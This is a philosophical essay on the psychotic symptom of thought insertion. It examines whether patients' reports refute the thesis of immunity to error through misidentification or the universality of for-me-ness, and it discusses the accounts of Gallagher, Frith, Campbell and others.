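# Thought insertion, immunity to error through misidentification, and the mineness of experience

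## What patients report and which two claims the reports threaten

Thought insertion is a symptom of psychosis in which people report that a thought occurring in their own mind belongs to someone else, or that someone else put it there. Psychiatrists associate it mainly with schizophrenia. Hoerl's *On Thought Insertion* starts from a definition that John Wing and colleagues wrote for clinical interviews in 1974, which describes a person's impression that "thoughts which are not his own are intruding into his mind". Philosophers took an interest because the symptom seemed to show people finding a thought by introspection and being wrong about whose it is, which many of them had thought impossible.

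In thought insertion, patients regard the thought itself as foreign. Clinicians distinguish this from influenced or "made" thinking, a different symptom in which patients say that an outside force makes them think strange things but still regard the thoughts as their own.

The German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider included thought insertion among the first-rank symptoms of schizophrenia, those he gave most weight in diagnosis. Mellor (1970) found thought insertion in 19.7% of patients with schizophrenia. Peralta and Cuesta (1999) found it in 19%, but also in 7.2% of patients with mood disorders and 8% of those with brief reactive psychoses, so it is not unique to schizophrenia. Under ICD-10, the World Health Organization's 1992 diagnostic manual, a month of thought insertion could be enough for a diagnosis of schizophrenia if the patient had no organic or mood disorder. Townsend and De Giorgi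 point out that its successor, ICD-11, and the American DSM-5 give first-rank symptoms less importance.

### Three reports

The best-known report comes from Mellor's paper, and Palmira builds his discussion on it in *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept*. A patient looks out of the window and thinks that the garden looks nice and the grass looks cool. Then the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a British television presenter, come in. "There are no other thoughts there, only his", the patient says, adding that Andrews treats the patient's mind like a screen and flashes his thoughts on to it like pictures. The blog post *Delusions of Thought Insertion and the Sense of Agency* raises the question of what it would be like for someone else to do their thinking in one's own mind.

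The patient never says what Andrews's thoughts were about. To have a definite example, Palmira takes the inserted thought to be that the garden looks nice. On the most natural reading, though, the patient counts that thought as their own, and Andrews's thoughts interrupt it. The philosophical arguments don't depend on what the inserted thoughts were about.

Other patients are much less certain. Hoerl quotes two from material Allison-Bolger gathered in 1999. One man described a thought that felt "pretty normal" and logical as it came in, and he wondered whether it was him. He decided "I don't think that was mine" only on reflection, and he wondered why he would think that at that time of day. A woman said that her own thoughts might have the same content, "but the feeling isn't the same". When the interviewer asked whether other people's thoughts had got into her head, she said this was possible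 but that she did not think of them in that way.

Hoerl observes that patients are typically much surer that a thought is not theirs than they are about how anyone else is involved. Those who offer an explanation differ widely. Mellor's patient names a celebrity, Andrews; others have named a hypnotist, the radio or an electrical machine, and John Haslam's 1810 account records James Tilly Matthews's conviction that "air-loom" machines could make ideas in people and steal others from them. Hoerl doubts that the disowning can be neatly separated from the attribution, with only the first treated as the disorder and the second as a normal mind's attempt to make sense of it. A sane person who lost track of where a thought came from would ask whether it was true or relevant, or why it had turned up, whereas these patients ask whose it is. An explanation of the disorder also has to cover why that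 question makes sense to them.

### Voices, obsessions and leaking thoughts

People who hear voices have an experience much like hearing someone speak, even when the voice seems to come from inside the head, whereas an inserted thought need not sound like anything. Karl Jaspers, whose textbook contains some of the early descriptions, remarked that nobody speaks such thoughts to the patient, and Mellor's patient mentions thoughts and pictures but no voice. The distinction is not always clear in practice, however. Nayani and David (1996) surveyed people with auditory hallucinations, and some of those who heard external voices described their inserted thoughts as unpleasant voices within.

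Obsessive thoughts resemble inserted thoughts more closely. They too arrive unbidden, and the sufferer cannot get rid of them. But people with obsessions still regard a hateful thought, such as that the gas may still be on, as their own. Hoerl tries to explain this difference using two experiments in which participants guessed which of two jars some coloured beads came from. One jar might hold 85 pink beads and 15 green, the other the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one jar without revealing which, and participants could ask for as many draws as they liked before deciding. Volans (1976) found that obsessional patients asked for 8.86 draws on average, against 4.8 in a control group. Garety and colleagues (1991) found the opposite in patients with schizophrenia, who asked for 2.38 draws against 5.38 in the controls, and who sometimes decided after a single bead.

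On Hoerl's reading, the obsessional patient keeps returning to a hypothesis that evidence fails to dismiss, but it remains the patient's own to consider. The patient with schizophrenia finds the question already answered without having worked out the answer, and might therefore feel like a bystander to it. The suggestion is ingenious but speculative. Hoerl concedes that the experiments tested only reasoning about probabilities, while thought insertion seems to involve something more general.

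Thought insertion also differs from the belief that others can read one's thoughts, or that one's thoughts leak out for others to pick up. Psychiatrists call the второй belief thought broadcast and define it in more than one way, but it involves thoughts passing outwards. Someone who fears that the neighbours can hear her thoughts has no doubt that the thoughts are hers, which is why the idea alarms her. In thought insertion, the thoughts seem to come in from outside, and the doubt is about whose they are.

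### "I have a broken arm" and "I am in pain"

The first of the two philosophical claims grew out of a contrast that Ludwig Wittgenstein drew in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students in the 1930s. He distinguished using the word "I" as object, as in "I have grown six inches" or "my arm is broken", from using it as subject, as in "I think it will rain" or "I have toothache". The speaker has to recognise a particular person only when using "I" as object.

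The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) retells his example with a person who lies in a tangle of bodies, sees a broken arm and judges "I have a broken arm". The arm may well be a neighbour's, in which case the person is right that somebody has a broken arm but wrong about who has it. It would have been sensible to look again and ask "is that arm mine?" If the same person feels pain in the ordinary way and judges "I am in pain", there is no such question to check, because the person did not first notice a pain and then work out whose it was.

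Sydney Shoemaker's paper of 1968, "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness", gave this feature of the second judgement its unlovely and permanent name, immunity to error through misidentification. On his formulation someone makes such an error when three things are true:

1. They know that some particular thing, *a*, is F.
2. They falsely believe that *a* is identical with *b*.
3. Because of that belief, they judge that *b* is F.

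In the tangle, *a* is the person whose arm is in view, F is the property of having a broken arm, and *b* is the one making the judgement. The false belief is "that person is me". A judgement is immune if, given the grounds on which someone makes it, no such false belief could be responsible for it. (Later writers recognise a second kind of misidentification, in which the grounds support "something is F" but not the judgement about which thing it is.)

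Immunity is weaker than infallibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who mistakes a sensation of cold for one of pain. Their judgement "I am in pain" is false, but they are wrong about what they feel, not about who feels it. Whether a judgement is immune also depends on its grounds. "I am jealous" may be immune when I judge it by introspection, but not when I judge it after overhearing my analyst say "Smith is jealous", if my name is Smith and the analyst was talking about a different Smith.

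With these qualifications, the immunity thesis is the claim that introspection-based self-ascriptions of present mental states cannot involve an error through misidentification. An introspection-based self-ascription is a judgement, such as "I am thinking that it is raining", that a person makes solely from their own awareness of the state. Palmira stresses that the thesis is universal, so a single counterexample would refute it, whether from a psychiatric patient or a philosophical thought experiment. Palmira also stresses that it covers only judgements made by introspection alone, so an error in a judgement that also draws on other evidence would not refute it.

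Shoemaker credited Wittgenstein with this thesis, and most of the later literature has followed him, but Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that no version of it appears in Wittgenstein's work. The *Blue Book* gives some support to her doubts. Wittgenstein there compares saying "I have pain" to moaning, and a moan is hardly a judgement about a particular person that is immune to one kind of error. In any case, thought insertion threatens Shoemaker's thesis, whose truth does not depend on whether Wittgenstein held it.

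### For-me-ness

The second claim concerns experience, and one can hold it without having any view about judgements. The sentence "honeysuckle has a sweet smell" and the experience of smelling honeysuckle are both about the same flower, but only the experience is like something for someone. *I Me Mine* (Guillot 2016), which gives this example, follows Joseph Levine and Uriah Kriegel in separating two aspects of this. *What* the experience is like, such as sweet, painful or reddish, changes from one experience to the next, but the fact that it is like something *for* the person who has it is supposed to stay the same. Kriegel calls this second aspect for-me-ness, the feature of being given to a subject, who is aware of the experience simply by having it, as nobody else is. It is not meant to be an additional quality alongside the sweetness. Kriegel and Dan Zahavi hold that every conscious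 experience has for-me-ness, and they also call it "mineness", while Guillot keeps "mineness" for a more demanding feature, the awareness of an experience *as* one's own.

### The two arguments

Let *T* be one of the thoughts that Mellor's patient attributes to Andrews. The argument against the immunity thesis runs as follows.

1. By introspection alone, the patient knows that someone is thinking *T*.
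2. On the same basis, the patient judges that Andrews is thinking *T* and that they themselves are not.
3. In fact the patient is thinking *T*, and Andrews is not.
4. So the patient is right that someone is thinking *T* and wrong about who it is.
5. So a judgement from introspection about who is thinking a present thought can involve an error through misidentification, and the immunity thesis is false.

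The argument against universal for-me-ness starts from the same report and makes a different use of it.

1. *T* is a conscious experience of the patient's.
2. When the patient says that *T* is not theirs, they describe correctly how *T* is present to them.
3. An experience that is present to someone as not theirs lacks for-me-ness.
4. So at least one conscious experience lacks for-me-ness, and for-me-ness is not universal.

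These two arguments are easy to confuse because both begin with a patient who says "not mine". The argument against the immunity thesis works only if Mellor's patient is mistaken about who is thinking, while the argument against for-me-ness works only if the patient has correctly described what the experience is like. Both could succeed, because someone can describe an experience accurately and still draw a false conclusion about its owner, but the success of one does not guarantee the success of the other.

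Suppose that *T* is present to the patient exactly as their other thoughts are, so that there is something it is like for the patient, and for nobody else, to have it. *T* then has for-me-ness. But the patient might be aware of *T* through introspection without being aware of whose thought it is, since on Guillot's account the concept of being aware of an experience does not include being aware that the experience is one's own. If the patient then attributes *T* to the wrong thinker, the immunity thesis fails even though *T* has for-me-ness.

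Suppose instead that *T* really does lack for-me-ness. The patient notices that something is missing and infers, perhaps partly from the thought's content or timing, that it must be somebody else's. The immunity thesis does not cover this inference, because it covers only judgements based on awareness of the state alone. The man who asked himself why he would think such a thing at that time of day seems to have reasoned in much this way. A patient might also experience a thought that does not feel like anyone's without judging who is thinking it. Such an experience would be a counterexample to universal for-me-ness, but it would involve no mistake about identity, since it would involve no judgement.

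The two claims are connected in one way. Some philosophers explain immunity by supposing that introspection presents a pain from the start as *my* pain, which leaves no step of identification that could go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this explanation. If some thoughts turned out to lack the "my", anyone who accepts the explanation would lose their reason for believing the immunity thesis, but they would not have refuted it. Gareth Evans explained immunity differently, by the fact that such judgements don't rest on identification, and that could be true whether or not experiences are presented as one's own.

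What the patient means by calling the thoughts "his" matters to both arguments. The sense of ownership is the experience that a thought or movement is occurring in me, and the sense of agency is the experience that I am producing or controlling it. Harry Frankfurt remarked in 1976 that a thought can occur in my mind without being something that I think, in the active sense in which I think a problem through. Hoerl reports that Lynn Stephens and George Graham read the patients' complaint in this light. On their view, the patients know whose mind the thought is occurring in but do not experience themselves as producing it. Mellor's patient gives this view some support, attributing the thoughts to Andrews but never suggesting that the mind they appear in is his.

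## Gallagher and the view that agency is lost while ownership remains

If someone pushes me from behind and I stumble, or a doctor lifts my arm to examine it, I feel that my body is moving but not that I am moving it. Shaun Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), uses these cases to distinguish two experiences that normally occur together. In both cases I have a sense of ownership but no sense of agency. When I reach for a cup, I have both and cannot tell them apart, which may be why people tend to assume that the owner of an action is its author.

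Gallagher thinks the same split can occur in thinking. He quotes a patient, first described by the British psychologist Chris Frith, who said that thoughts like "Kill God" came from a man called Chris. "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't", the patient said. Separating ownership from agency resolves the apparent contradiction. The thought occurs in the patient's mind, as the stumble occurs in my body, but the patient has no sense of producing it.

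Stephens and Graham read the reports in much the same way, and in their book *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2000) they call ownership "subjectivity". According to Schofield's *On the Phenomenon of Inserted Thoughts* (2006), a thought is mine in this sense if it belongs to my psychological history, whether or not thinking it is something I do.

The view also fits a related symptom, the delusion of control, in which patients say that an outside force moves their bodies. Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, quotes a patient who says that "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them". The patient does not doubt whose fingers they are. If thought insertion is the same complaint about thinking, the distinction between agency and ownership applies to both symptoms, and we need not suppose that patients have lost track of which mind is theirs.

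De Haan and de Bruin (2009) argue that the senses of agency and ownership modulate each other, and prefer to speak of blends of the two in varying degrees. Champagne (2011), in *Can "I" prevent you from entering my mind?*, takes a case from Gallagher that gives them some support. NASA engineers controlled a remote robot's arms while wearing goggles that hid their own bodies, and one of them caught himself worrying that a dropped wrench would land on his leg. Controlling the arms seems to have produced a feeling of ownership. But this doesn't show that losing control must take ownership away, and the example of being pushed suggests that it need not.

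### Why Gallagher thinks immunity survives

The argument against the immunity thesis works only if a patient is wrong about who is thinking *T*. Gallagher (2000), in *Self-reference and schizophrenia*, denies that patients make this mistake. Mellor's patient complains that Andrews's thoughts are turning up in the patient's own head, not that the patient has become telepathic and is reading them in Andrews's. So the patient is right about whose stream of consciousness contains *T*, and Gallagher thinks the patient could not be wrong about this, because knowing it requires no act of identification. The patient is wrong only about who caused *T*. On that question, Gallagher says, the patient uses "I" as object, as in "I have a broken arm", and the immunity thesis never covered that use.

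This defence depends on what "I am thinking that it is raining" means. If it means only that the thought is occurring in me, patients never deny it of their inserted thoughts, so their reports don't threaten the thesis. But it could also mean that I am producing the thought, which patients do deny, seemingly on the basis of introspection. Gallagher must therefore hold that a judgement about who produces a thought goes beyond introspection. This is plausible for movement, since I may not know what made my arm jerk, but it is less obvious for thinking. Someone doing a sum in their head would ordinarily claim to know that they are doing it, without offering any evidence.

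Champagne agrees that immunity survives but objects that the clinical evidence played no part in establishing it. Gallagher had promised that if scientists found the mechanism that fails in thought insertion, they would also have found what normally protects people from error about themselves. But he defends the thesis by appealing to the *impossibility* of misidentifying one's own stream of consciousness. Champagne points out that no brain scan or interview could show this to be impossible. The criticism seems fair as far as the truth of the thesis goes. The mechanism would still be worth finding if it explained why people normally feel that they produce their thoughts, which is a separate question.

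Champagne argues that every report a patient makes begins with an unspoken "I think that", even when it continues "someone else thinks that the garden looks nice". But this prefix shows only that the patient owns the judgement about *T*, which was never in doubt. I can think that my neighbour thinks the garden looks nice without my neighbour's thought being mine. The argument that *T* itself belongs to the patient has to rely on the patient's admission that *T* is occurring in their mind, and Gallagher's version is better on this point.

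### Frith's comparator

The push illustrates what losing agency might be like, but it doesn't explain how a patient could lose it without being pushed. Frith's answer grew out of an old problem about eye movements. When I turn my eyes, the image slides across my retina, yet the room seems to stay still. If I close one eye and press gently on the lid of the other, the image slides again, but this time the room seems to wobble. Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, uses this demonstration to introduce an explanation that Roger Sperry and, independently, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. When the brain commands the eye muscles to move, it also sends the visual system a signal that lets it discount the coming change in the image. Pressing on the eyelid produces no such signal, so the room seems to move.

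Frith's comparator model extends this to action in general. If I reach for a cup, the steps are these:

1. I form an intention to move my hand to the cup.
2. My motor system sends a command to the muscles and makes a copy of the command, the efference copy.
3. From the copy, a mechanism called a forward model predicts where my hand will go and what the movement will feel like.
4. A comparator checks the prediction against the intention. It can do this before any sensation has come back from the hand, which allows very fast corrections.
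5. Sensations arrive from the moving hand, and a second comparator checks them against what I intended.

In Gallagher's diagram of the model, a match at step 4 gives me the sense of agency and a match at step 5 the sense of ownership. If the forward model fails, or the copy does not form properly, there is no match at step 4. Sensations still arrive, so I feel that I am moving but not that I am causing the movement, even if my hand does what I meant it to. The diagram fits the push poorly, because someone who stumbles has no intention for the sensations to match but still has the sense of ownership.

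The best evidence for the model concerns movement, and Frith's 2005 review collects it. People normally feel their own touch as less intense than the same touch from someone else, presumably because they have predicted it. Patients with delusions of control rate the two as equally intense. Healthy people notice when a video image of their moving hand is off by more than about 15 degrees or 150 milliseconds. Patients with schizophrenia are worse at this, particularly if they have delusions of control.

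Other findings in the same review make it hard to believe that one faulty comparator is responsible. Patients tighten their grip in advance at the normal time when they lift an object, which requires prediction. In an experiment by Knoblich and colleagues, participants drew circles on a pad while a screen showed their movements with discrepancies added. Patients with delusions or hallucinations were worse at noticing the discrepancies, yet they adjusted their movements to compensate as well as the other participants did. Some part of the system must have registered the mismatch in order to correct it. Frith concludes that automatic prediction still works in schizophrenia, and that patients have trouble when they have to attend to their actions consciously. Impaired prediction also seems insufficient to cause delusions of control, since patients with parietal lobe damage have impaired prediction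 and struggle to recognise their own actions on a screen, but do not report these delusions.

### Can anyone intend to think?

Irwin Feinberg suggested in 1978 that the brain might monitor thinking in the way it monitors movement, and Frith developed the idea in 1992. Frith wrote that thinking normally comes with "a sense of effort and deliberate choice", and that a thought without it might well seem alien. In this model, the intention to think corresponds to the intention to move, and the thought to the movement. If the monitoring system fails to register the intention, the patient experiences the thought as though they had never meant to think it. Gallagher reports in *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia* (2004) that the philosopher John Campbell called this the simplest theory with any prospect of explaining the sense of agency.

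Gallagher came to argue that the motor prediction model cannot explain thought insertion, though he allows that a fault in motor prediction might explain delusions of control. The best-known difficulty with the model is a regress, which *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* (Sterzer, Mishara and colleagues, 2016) traces to Kathleen Akins and Daniel Dennett. If I must intend each thought before I think it, and an intention to think is itself a thought, then I must first intend to have the intention, and so on without end.

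Frith could stop the regress by treating the intention as an unconscious brain state rather than a further thought. But the comparator could check whether "the grass looks cool" is the thought I intended only if that state already specified that the grass looks cool. In that case, the content of the thought is fixed before the thinking starts, and it is no longer clear what the intention adds.

The purpose of such a comparator is also unclear. An animal has to know whether the scene moved or its eyes did, but people don't normally need to sort their own thoughts from other people's, since other people's thoughts don't turn up in their heads. Campbell proposed that the mechanism keeps a train of thought on course. Gallagher replied that the thoughts are already conscious, so the thinker can notice when they wander, and there is no reason to expect an unconscious mechanism to do this better.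 Langland-Hassan, who reports this exchange, adds that keeping thoughts on course differs from establishing who produced them, so a failure at the first would not obviously make a thought seem to be Chris's.

Most thinking also involves little effort. Schofield considers this perhaps the worst problem for Frith's account, since a missing sense of effort cannot distinguish inserted thoughts if most other thoughts lack it too. Frith eventually stopped using the model to explain thought insertion. Sterzer and colleagues quote him conceding that more general prediction-based accounts don't plausibly explain it either, and calling this ironic because he had devised the comparator theory to do so.

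### The tune in the head

The failure of Frith's mechanism doesn't refute Gallagher's description, since patients might still lack a sense of agency for some other reason. But the description itself faces a simpler objection. Langland-Hassan observes that anyone who has had a song stuck in their head has had a thought that they owned but did not feel they were producing. People don't attribute such thoughts to someone else. Patients with influenced thinking also seem to lack a sense of agency, yet they call the thoughts their own. If a sense of agency is missing in all three cases, its absence can't be what makes an inserted thought seem alien.

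Gallagher's reply depends on his account of agency, which he takes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl held that experience is never confined to an instant. Someone listening to the notes C, D and E still hears C and D in some sense when E sounds, and already has some expectation of what will follow. Husserl called this hold on the immediate past *retention* and the openness to what is about to come *protention*. Protention is easiest to notice when it fails, as when a pianist hits a wrong note. It also occurs in reading, where someone who has reached "George quickly swallowed" already expects certain words more than others.

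In *How the Body Shapes the Mind* (2005), Gallagher suggests that retention gives us the sense of ownership of our thoughts and protention the sense of agency. When I work through a problem, I sense where my thinking is heading. This anticipation is part of the thinking, so I don't have to check the thought against a plan, which avoids the regress.

It also gives him a way to distinguish the tune from the inserted thought. When an unwelcome memory comes back, I don't feel that I am producing it, but protention is still working, so I can feel the memory coming and have some idea where it is going, even if the idea is only that it might go anywhere. If protention itself broke down for a moment, Gallagher argues, a thought would appear suddenly and ready-made. The patient would feel neither that they were producing it nor that it was welling up from their own mind. He adds that emotionally charged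 material may set off each breakdown, since inserted thoughts come only now and then and often concern particular people or themes.

Schofield doubts that thinking could survive such a breakdown. In Husserl's scheme, protention includes both an anticipation of what will come next, such as the note D, and a sense that whatever comes next will be part of my experience. The specific anticipation often fails without harm, and then I am surprised. To remove even the sense that a thought is welling up in me, Gallagher needs the more general sense to fail. But specific anticipation depends on that general sense, so without it there would be no anticipation at all, and experience would shrink to disconnected instants. Some patients do describe something like this. One said that everything was "in bits", like a torn photograph that had to be put together again whenever he moved. Mellor's patient,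 by contrast, looks out at an orderly garden and has orderly thoughts about it. Schofield's objection depends on Husserl being right about the structure of consciousness, and Gallagher could give up Husserl's account. He would then need another explanation of how anticipation can fail for one thought and remain intact for the thoughts around it.

Stephens and Graham explain the difference by what the thought is about. On their view, people take themselves to be the agent of a thought when it makes sense given what they believe and want, and the kind of person they take themselves to be. A patient who finds "Kill God" in mind and cannot explain it in these terms concludes that they are not its agent. A tune doesn't fit either, but it only repeats something heard before and needs no intelligence to produce it. Inserted thoughts, however, seem pointed and relevant to the patient's life. So the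 patient reasons, in effect, that some intelligence produced the thought and that, since it wasn't their own, it must have been someone else's.

The great merit of this account is that it explains both why the thought seems foreign and why it seems to come from a person. But it faces two kinds of counterexample. Some alien voices fit what the hearer wants. Langland-Hassan cites a young woman who heard her dead father and grandmother giving her sensible advice on buying a car. He also points out that hardly anything fits a person's picture of themselves worse than the belief that strangers put thoughts into their head. By Stephens and Graham's rule, that belief should also feel inserted, yet patients claim it as their own.

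Gallagher objects that people don't work out their agency in this way. When I raise my arm, I don't consult my life story to see whether I was the one who raised it. Sterzer and Mishara interviewed a man whose case is harder to place. He attributed the thought of buying bananas to someone else, who he said seemed to be in a supermarket at the time. A person with ordinary wants would have no reason to disown the content of that thought. It bothered him because he hadn't been thinking about the supermarket and the thought interrupted him. The thought didn't fit with the ones just before it, which is closer to Gallagher's account, based on anticipation, than to Stephens and Graham's, based on self-image.

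### Why it is someone else's

Champagne argues that even if Gallagher is right about the suddenness, a thought that appears without warning need not seem to be another person's. He suggests that it could as easily give the patient a delusional sense of omnipotence. In Gallagher's original account, the patient ascribes the thought to someone only at a later stage, when reflecting on the odd experience. Champagne argues that this reflection would then explain the symptom, leaving little for the missing anticipation to explain. The reflection also resembles the comparison that Gallagher wanted to do without, since the patient looks back at a thought already in memory and judges whether it came from oneself.

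Gallagher has tried to explain how the experience itself could present a thought as someone else's. Some of the same brain areas are active when I perform a movement and when I watch someone else perform it, so the brain needs another way to identify whose action it is, which researchers call the "Who?" system. If failures of anticipation disrupted that system, a thought might seem to be another's from the start, and the patient who attributes thoughts to Andrews would be reporting the experience accurately. Gallagher offers this tentatively, and in a 2009 paper he admitted that accounts which start from disrupted experience seem unable to explain why a patient should conclude that someone else is acting on them, rather than that something has gone wrong in their own motor system.

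After certain injuries to the front of the brain or to the fibres that connect its two halves, one hand may grab doorknobs or scribble with a pencil against its owner's wishes. Frith notes that patients with this condition, called "anarchic hand", try to restrain the hand and typically say that something is wrong with it, but they don't say that anybody is controlling it. By contrast, patients with delusions of control say that an alien force is responsible for their hands' movements, even though their hands do what they intend and they make no attempt to stop them.

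Frith therefore added a second factor, a strong impression that someone is acting. When people press a button that causes a tone, they judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. The effect is as strong when they watch another person press the button, but it disappears when a machine does it. It therefore seems to depend on whether someone acted, but not on who. Preliminary results suggested that the effect is exaggerated in schizophrenia. A patient who has a strong impression that someone is acting, but doesn't feel in control, would naturally conclude that someone else is acting.

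This is the simplest answer from this side of the debate, but Frith built it for actions. He infers that delusions of control should occur with actions that have an intended effect, such as the tone, and not with those that lack one, but he knew of no reports confirming this. A passing thought about bananas has no obvious intended effect. The account also doesn't explain why one patient attributes the thoughts to Andrews and another to a man called Chris, though that may be too much to ask of any general theory.

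### Prediction without a comparator

Langland-Hassan keeps the idea that the brain discounts the effects of its own activity but drops the comparison. A film editor who knows that certain useless frames always follow a red one can order their deletion in advance, without making a second film to compare with the first. Similarly, the brain could filter out the expected effects of an action without first constructing an image of them. If thinking works this way, nothing has to predict or intend the thought "the grass looks cool", so there is no regress.

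Langland-Hassan applies the filter to inner speech, the silent talking that accompanies much of our thinking. Inner speech seems to share mechanisms with speaking aloud, since people stumble over "unique New York" whether they say it silently or out loud. In healthy people the auditory cortex responds less during both kinds of speech, but Ford and Mathalon (2004) found no such reduction in patients prone to hearing voices. Without the filter, he suggests, inner speech would be as faint as one's own silent words but would unfold like someone else's speech. A tune in the head doesn't seem alien because it passes through a working filter.

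Some patients might call this hybrid a voice and others an inserted thought, and he suspects that the two symptoms are often the same experience described differently. Junginger and Frame (1985) asked 26 patients to rate their voices from 1, entirely inside the head, to 10, clearly outside it, and 11 of them chose 5 or below. But Evans and colleagues (2000) found that patients who hear voices were as good as other patients at judging silently whether written words rhyme or sound the same, though a general defect in inner speech should make them worse at it. Langland-Hassan replies that such tasks may occupy inner speech too fully for the fault to show. He also admits that he can't yet say why the filter fails only some of the time. The account is also limited to thoughts in words, whereas Mellor's patient compares the inserted thoughts to pictures flashed on a screen.

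Langland-Hassan uses findings from virtual reality to explain why patients believe what the unfiltered speech suggests. People who had to edge round a deep pit in a virtual room showed a raised heart rate if the display refreshed more than 15 times a second, although they knew there was no pit. He takes this to show that perception brings a degree of belief with it, whatever else a person knows. This explains well why an experience can remain compelling, but a raised heart rate falls far short of insisting for months that the pit is real.

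Sterzer and colleagues abandon the analogy between thinking and acting. They start from a general theory that the brain continually predicts its own input and weights its errors according to how precise it takes the prediction and the input to be. Normally, the brain uses the thoughts a person has just had to predict the next one, which is therefore unsurprising. If those predictions become too imprecise, an ordinary thought registers as a large error and takes on undue importance. It seems to come from nowhere, almost as a sound or a flash would, and the patient looks for an external cause. Sterzer and colleagues cite as a precedent the psychiatrist Wilhelm Mayer-Gross, who took mescaline in experiments at Heidelberg in the 1920s and reported that thoughts became "sensory", so that one perceived them as alien rather than merely judging them to be so.

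This account fits the case of the man with the bananas very well, and it requires neither an intention to think nor unusual content. It is close to Gallagher's idea of a failed anticipation, except that the prediction need only become imprecise. Schofield's objection therefore has less force against it, since a person with vague expectations can still have a continuous stream of thought. But Sterzer and colleagues do no better than Gallagher at explaining why a patient would attribute a startling thought to another thinker. They suppose that the patient is trying to explain the experience, but the patient could have explained it as a stray thought.

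## Campbell and Coliva on whether the patient misidentifies the thinker

Gallagher's defence of the immunity thesis depends on separating whose mind a thought is in from who produced it. He allows that patients are wrong about who produced an inserted thought, but he doesn't count this as a mistake about whose thought it is. John Campbell had already taken the opposite view in *Schizophrenia, the Space of Reasons, and Thinking as a Motor Process* (1999), where he argued that having produced a thought is part of what makes it mine. If he is right, a patient who is wrong about who produced an inserted thought is also wrong about whose thought it is, which threatens the immunity thesis. Annalisa Coliva objected, Campbell replied, and Coliva responded to his reply, all in one 2002 issue of *Philosophy, Psychiatry, & Psychology*.

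### Two ways for a thought to be mine

Patients know about inserted thoughts as directly as they know about their own. Mellor's patient doesn't have to ask Andrews what he is thinking. Campbell therefore accepts that the thought is in one sense the patient's, "just because it has been successfully inserted into his mind" (quoted in Bermúdez 2018, *Bodily Ownership, Psychological Ownership, and Psychopathology*). But patients insist that the thought remains someone else's, and they mean more than that someone else had the idea first. If you tell me that it is going to rain and I believe you, the idea came from you but the thought I now have is mine, whereas patients deny that an inserted thought is theirs even in this sense.

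Campbell concludes that the ordinary notion of owning a thought has two strands, which I will call awareness and authorship. A thought is mine in the awareness sense if I know of it by introspection and can ascribe it to myself, and in the authorship sense if I formed it. We normally have no reason to distinguish them, because the person who is aware of a thought is also the person who formed it.

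Bermúdez expresses the distinction as two judgements, "I am thinking this thought" and "I am the producer of this thought". Someone who says "this is my thought" ordinarily means both. Patients accept that they are thinking the inserted thought, which is why it distresses them, but deny that they produced it. If owning a thought only meant being able to ascribe it to oneself, they would be contradicting themselves. Bermúdez objects that this would trivialise a serious and disturbing disorder.

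People can ordinarily have a thought in mind and disown it, but patients describe something different. If you suggest that the butler did it and I reply "I don't think that", the idea in a sense goes through my mind, because I have to consider it in order to reject it. But I am rejecting a proposed answer to a question. According to Hoerl, patients seem instead to find an answer already in place, to a question that they either never asked or did not settle themselves. Campbell's notion of authorship is meant to explain what is missing in the patients' case.

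### Thinking as a motor process

On Hoerl's reconstruction of the 1999 paper, Campbell holds that I form a thought, and so am its author, if my background beliefs, desires and interests caused it in the right way. For example, a gardener and a tired walker may look at the same lawn, and the gardener may think that it needs cutting while the walker thinks how cool the grass looks. Each thought belongs to its thinker partly because of the interests that led to it.

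Some patients appeal to the same idea. Hoerl mentions a man who said that a friend must have formed one of his thoughts, because it was about films. He had no interest in films himself, but his friend spent a lot of time on them.

People rarely work out where their thoughts came from in this way, so Campbell needs another explanation of how they normally know. He compares thinking with holding a conversation. When I reply to a question, I usually find something relevant to say without consciously going over what the words mean, because unconscious processes use my knowledge of the language to guide the reply. He proposes that an unconscious mechanism similarly uses my beliefs, desires and interests to keep my thoughts on track. I experience its success as a sense of taking an active part in my thinking.

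Frith's comparator model could fill in the details. My beliefs, desires and interests would lead to an instruction to think that the grass looks cool, and I would have a sense of having formed the thought if the comparator matched it with a copy of that instruction. This supports Campbell's distinction because the thought can occur without the match. If the copy is missing, my beliefs and desires still produce the thought and I still know that I am having it, but I have no sense of having formed it. I would then have some reason to deny that I formed the thought, even though I did.

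An inserted thought therefore need not be out of character. The man in Allison-Bolger's material found an incoming thought logical and said that it "fits with what I suspect". This is consistent with Campbell's account, since the thought may have come from the man's own beliefs even though he couldn't recognise that it had. The case is harder for Stephens and Graham to explain, because they hold that a thought seems alien when it doesn't fit the patient's view of themselves.

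Campbell's account faces the same objections as Frith's model, including the regress of intentions to think. Frith has also lost confidence in the model, which weakens the scientific case for a separate mechanism of authorship. But awareness and authorship could still differ if no comparator connects them. A person can accept that we credit thoughts to the people who formed them without having a theory of how the brain keeps track of this.

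### What the mechanism would tell me

Hoerl has a different worry, which applies even if a mechanism of this kind exists. According to the simulation theory of how we understand other people, I predict what my sister will think by imagining myself in her position, allowing for the ways she differs from me. Jane Heal, whom Hoerl quotes, describes this as recreating the other person's thought processes in oneself. I reason mostly from my own background beliefs, and my reasoning has to stay on track for the prediction to be good. So the mechanism that guides my own thinking is presumably working normally. Yet when I arrive at "those roses need pruning", I take it to be my sister's thought. Hoerl concludes that the mechanism can't be how I tell whose thought it is.

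Campbell can reasonably reply that the imagining is something I did, and I don't disown it. I attribute to my sister another thought with the same content, which she may or may not have. The two would be different *tokens*, or particular occurrences, of one type of thought, and Campbell's account of authorship is about tokens. But this reply makes the mechanism less informative than it first seemed. The mechanism might show that my own mind is doing the thinking without showing that the thought reflects my particular beliefs and interests.

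Hoerl's other objection is harder to answer. Keeping a train of thought on track means keeping it relevant and coherent, and the standards for this don't depend on who is thinking. If a step in an argument doesn't follow, it doesn't follow for anyone. A failed check on relevance might therefore make me think "that's beside the point", but it wouldn't explain why patients ask whose thought it is. Campbell can say that the failure removes the sense of being the author, and that someone without that sense will naturally wonder who the author is. But a person with a tune in their head also lacks that sense and doesn't wonder whose thought it is.

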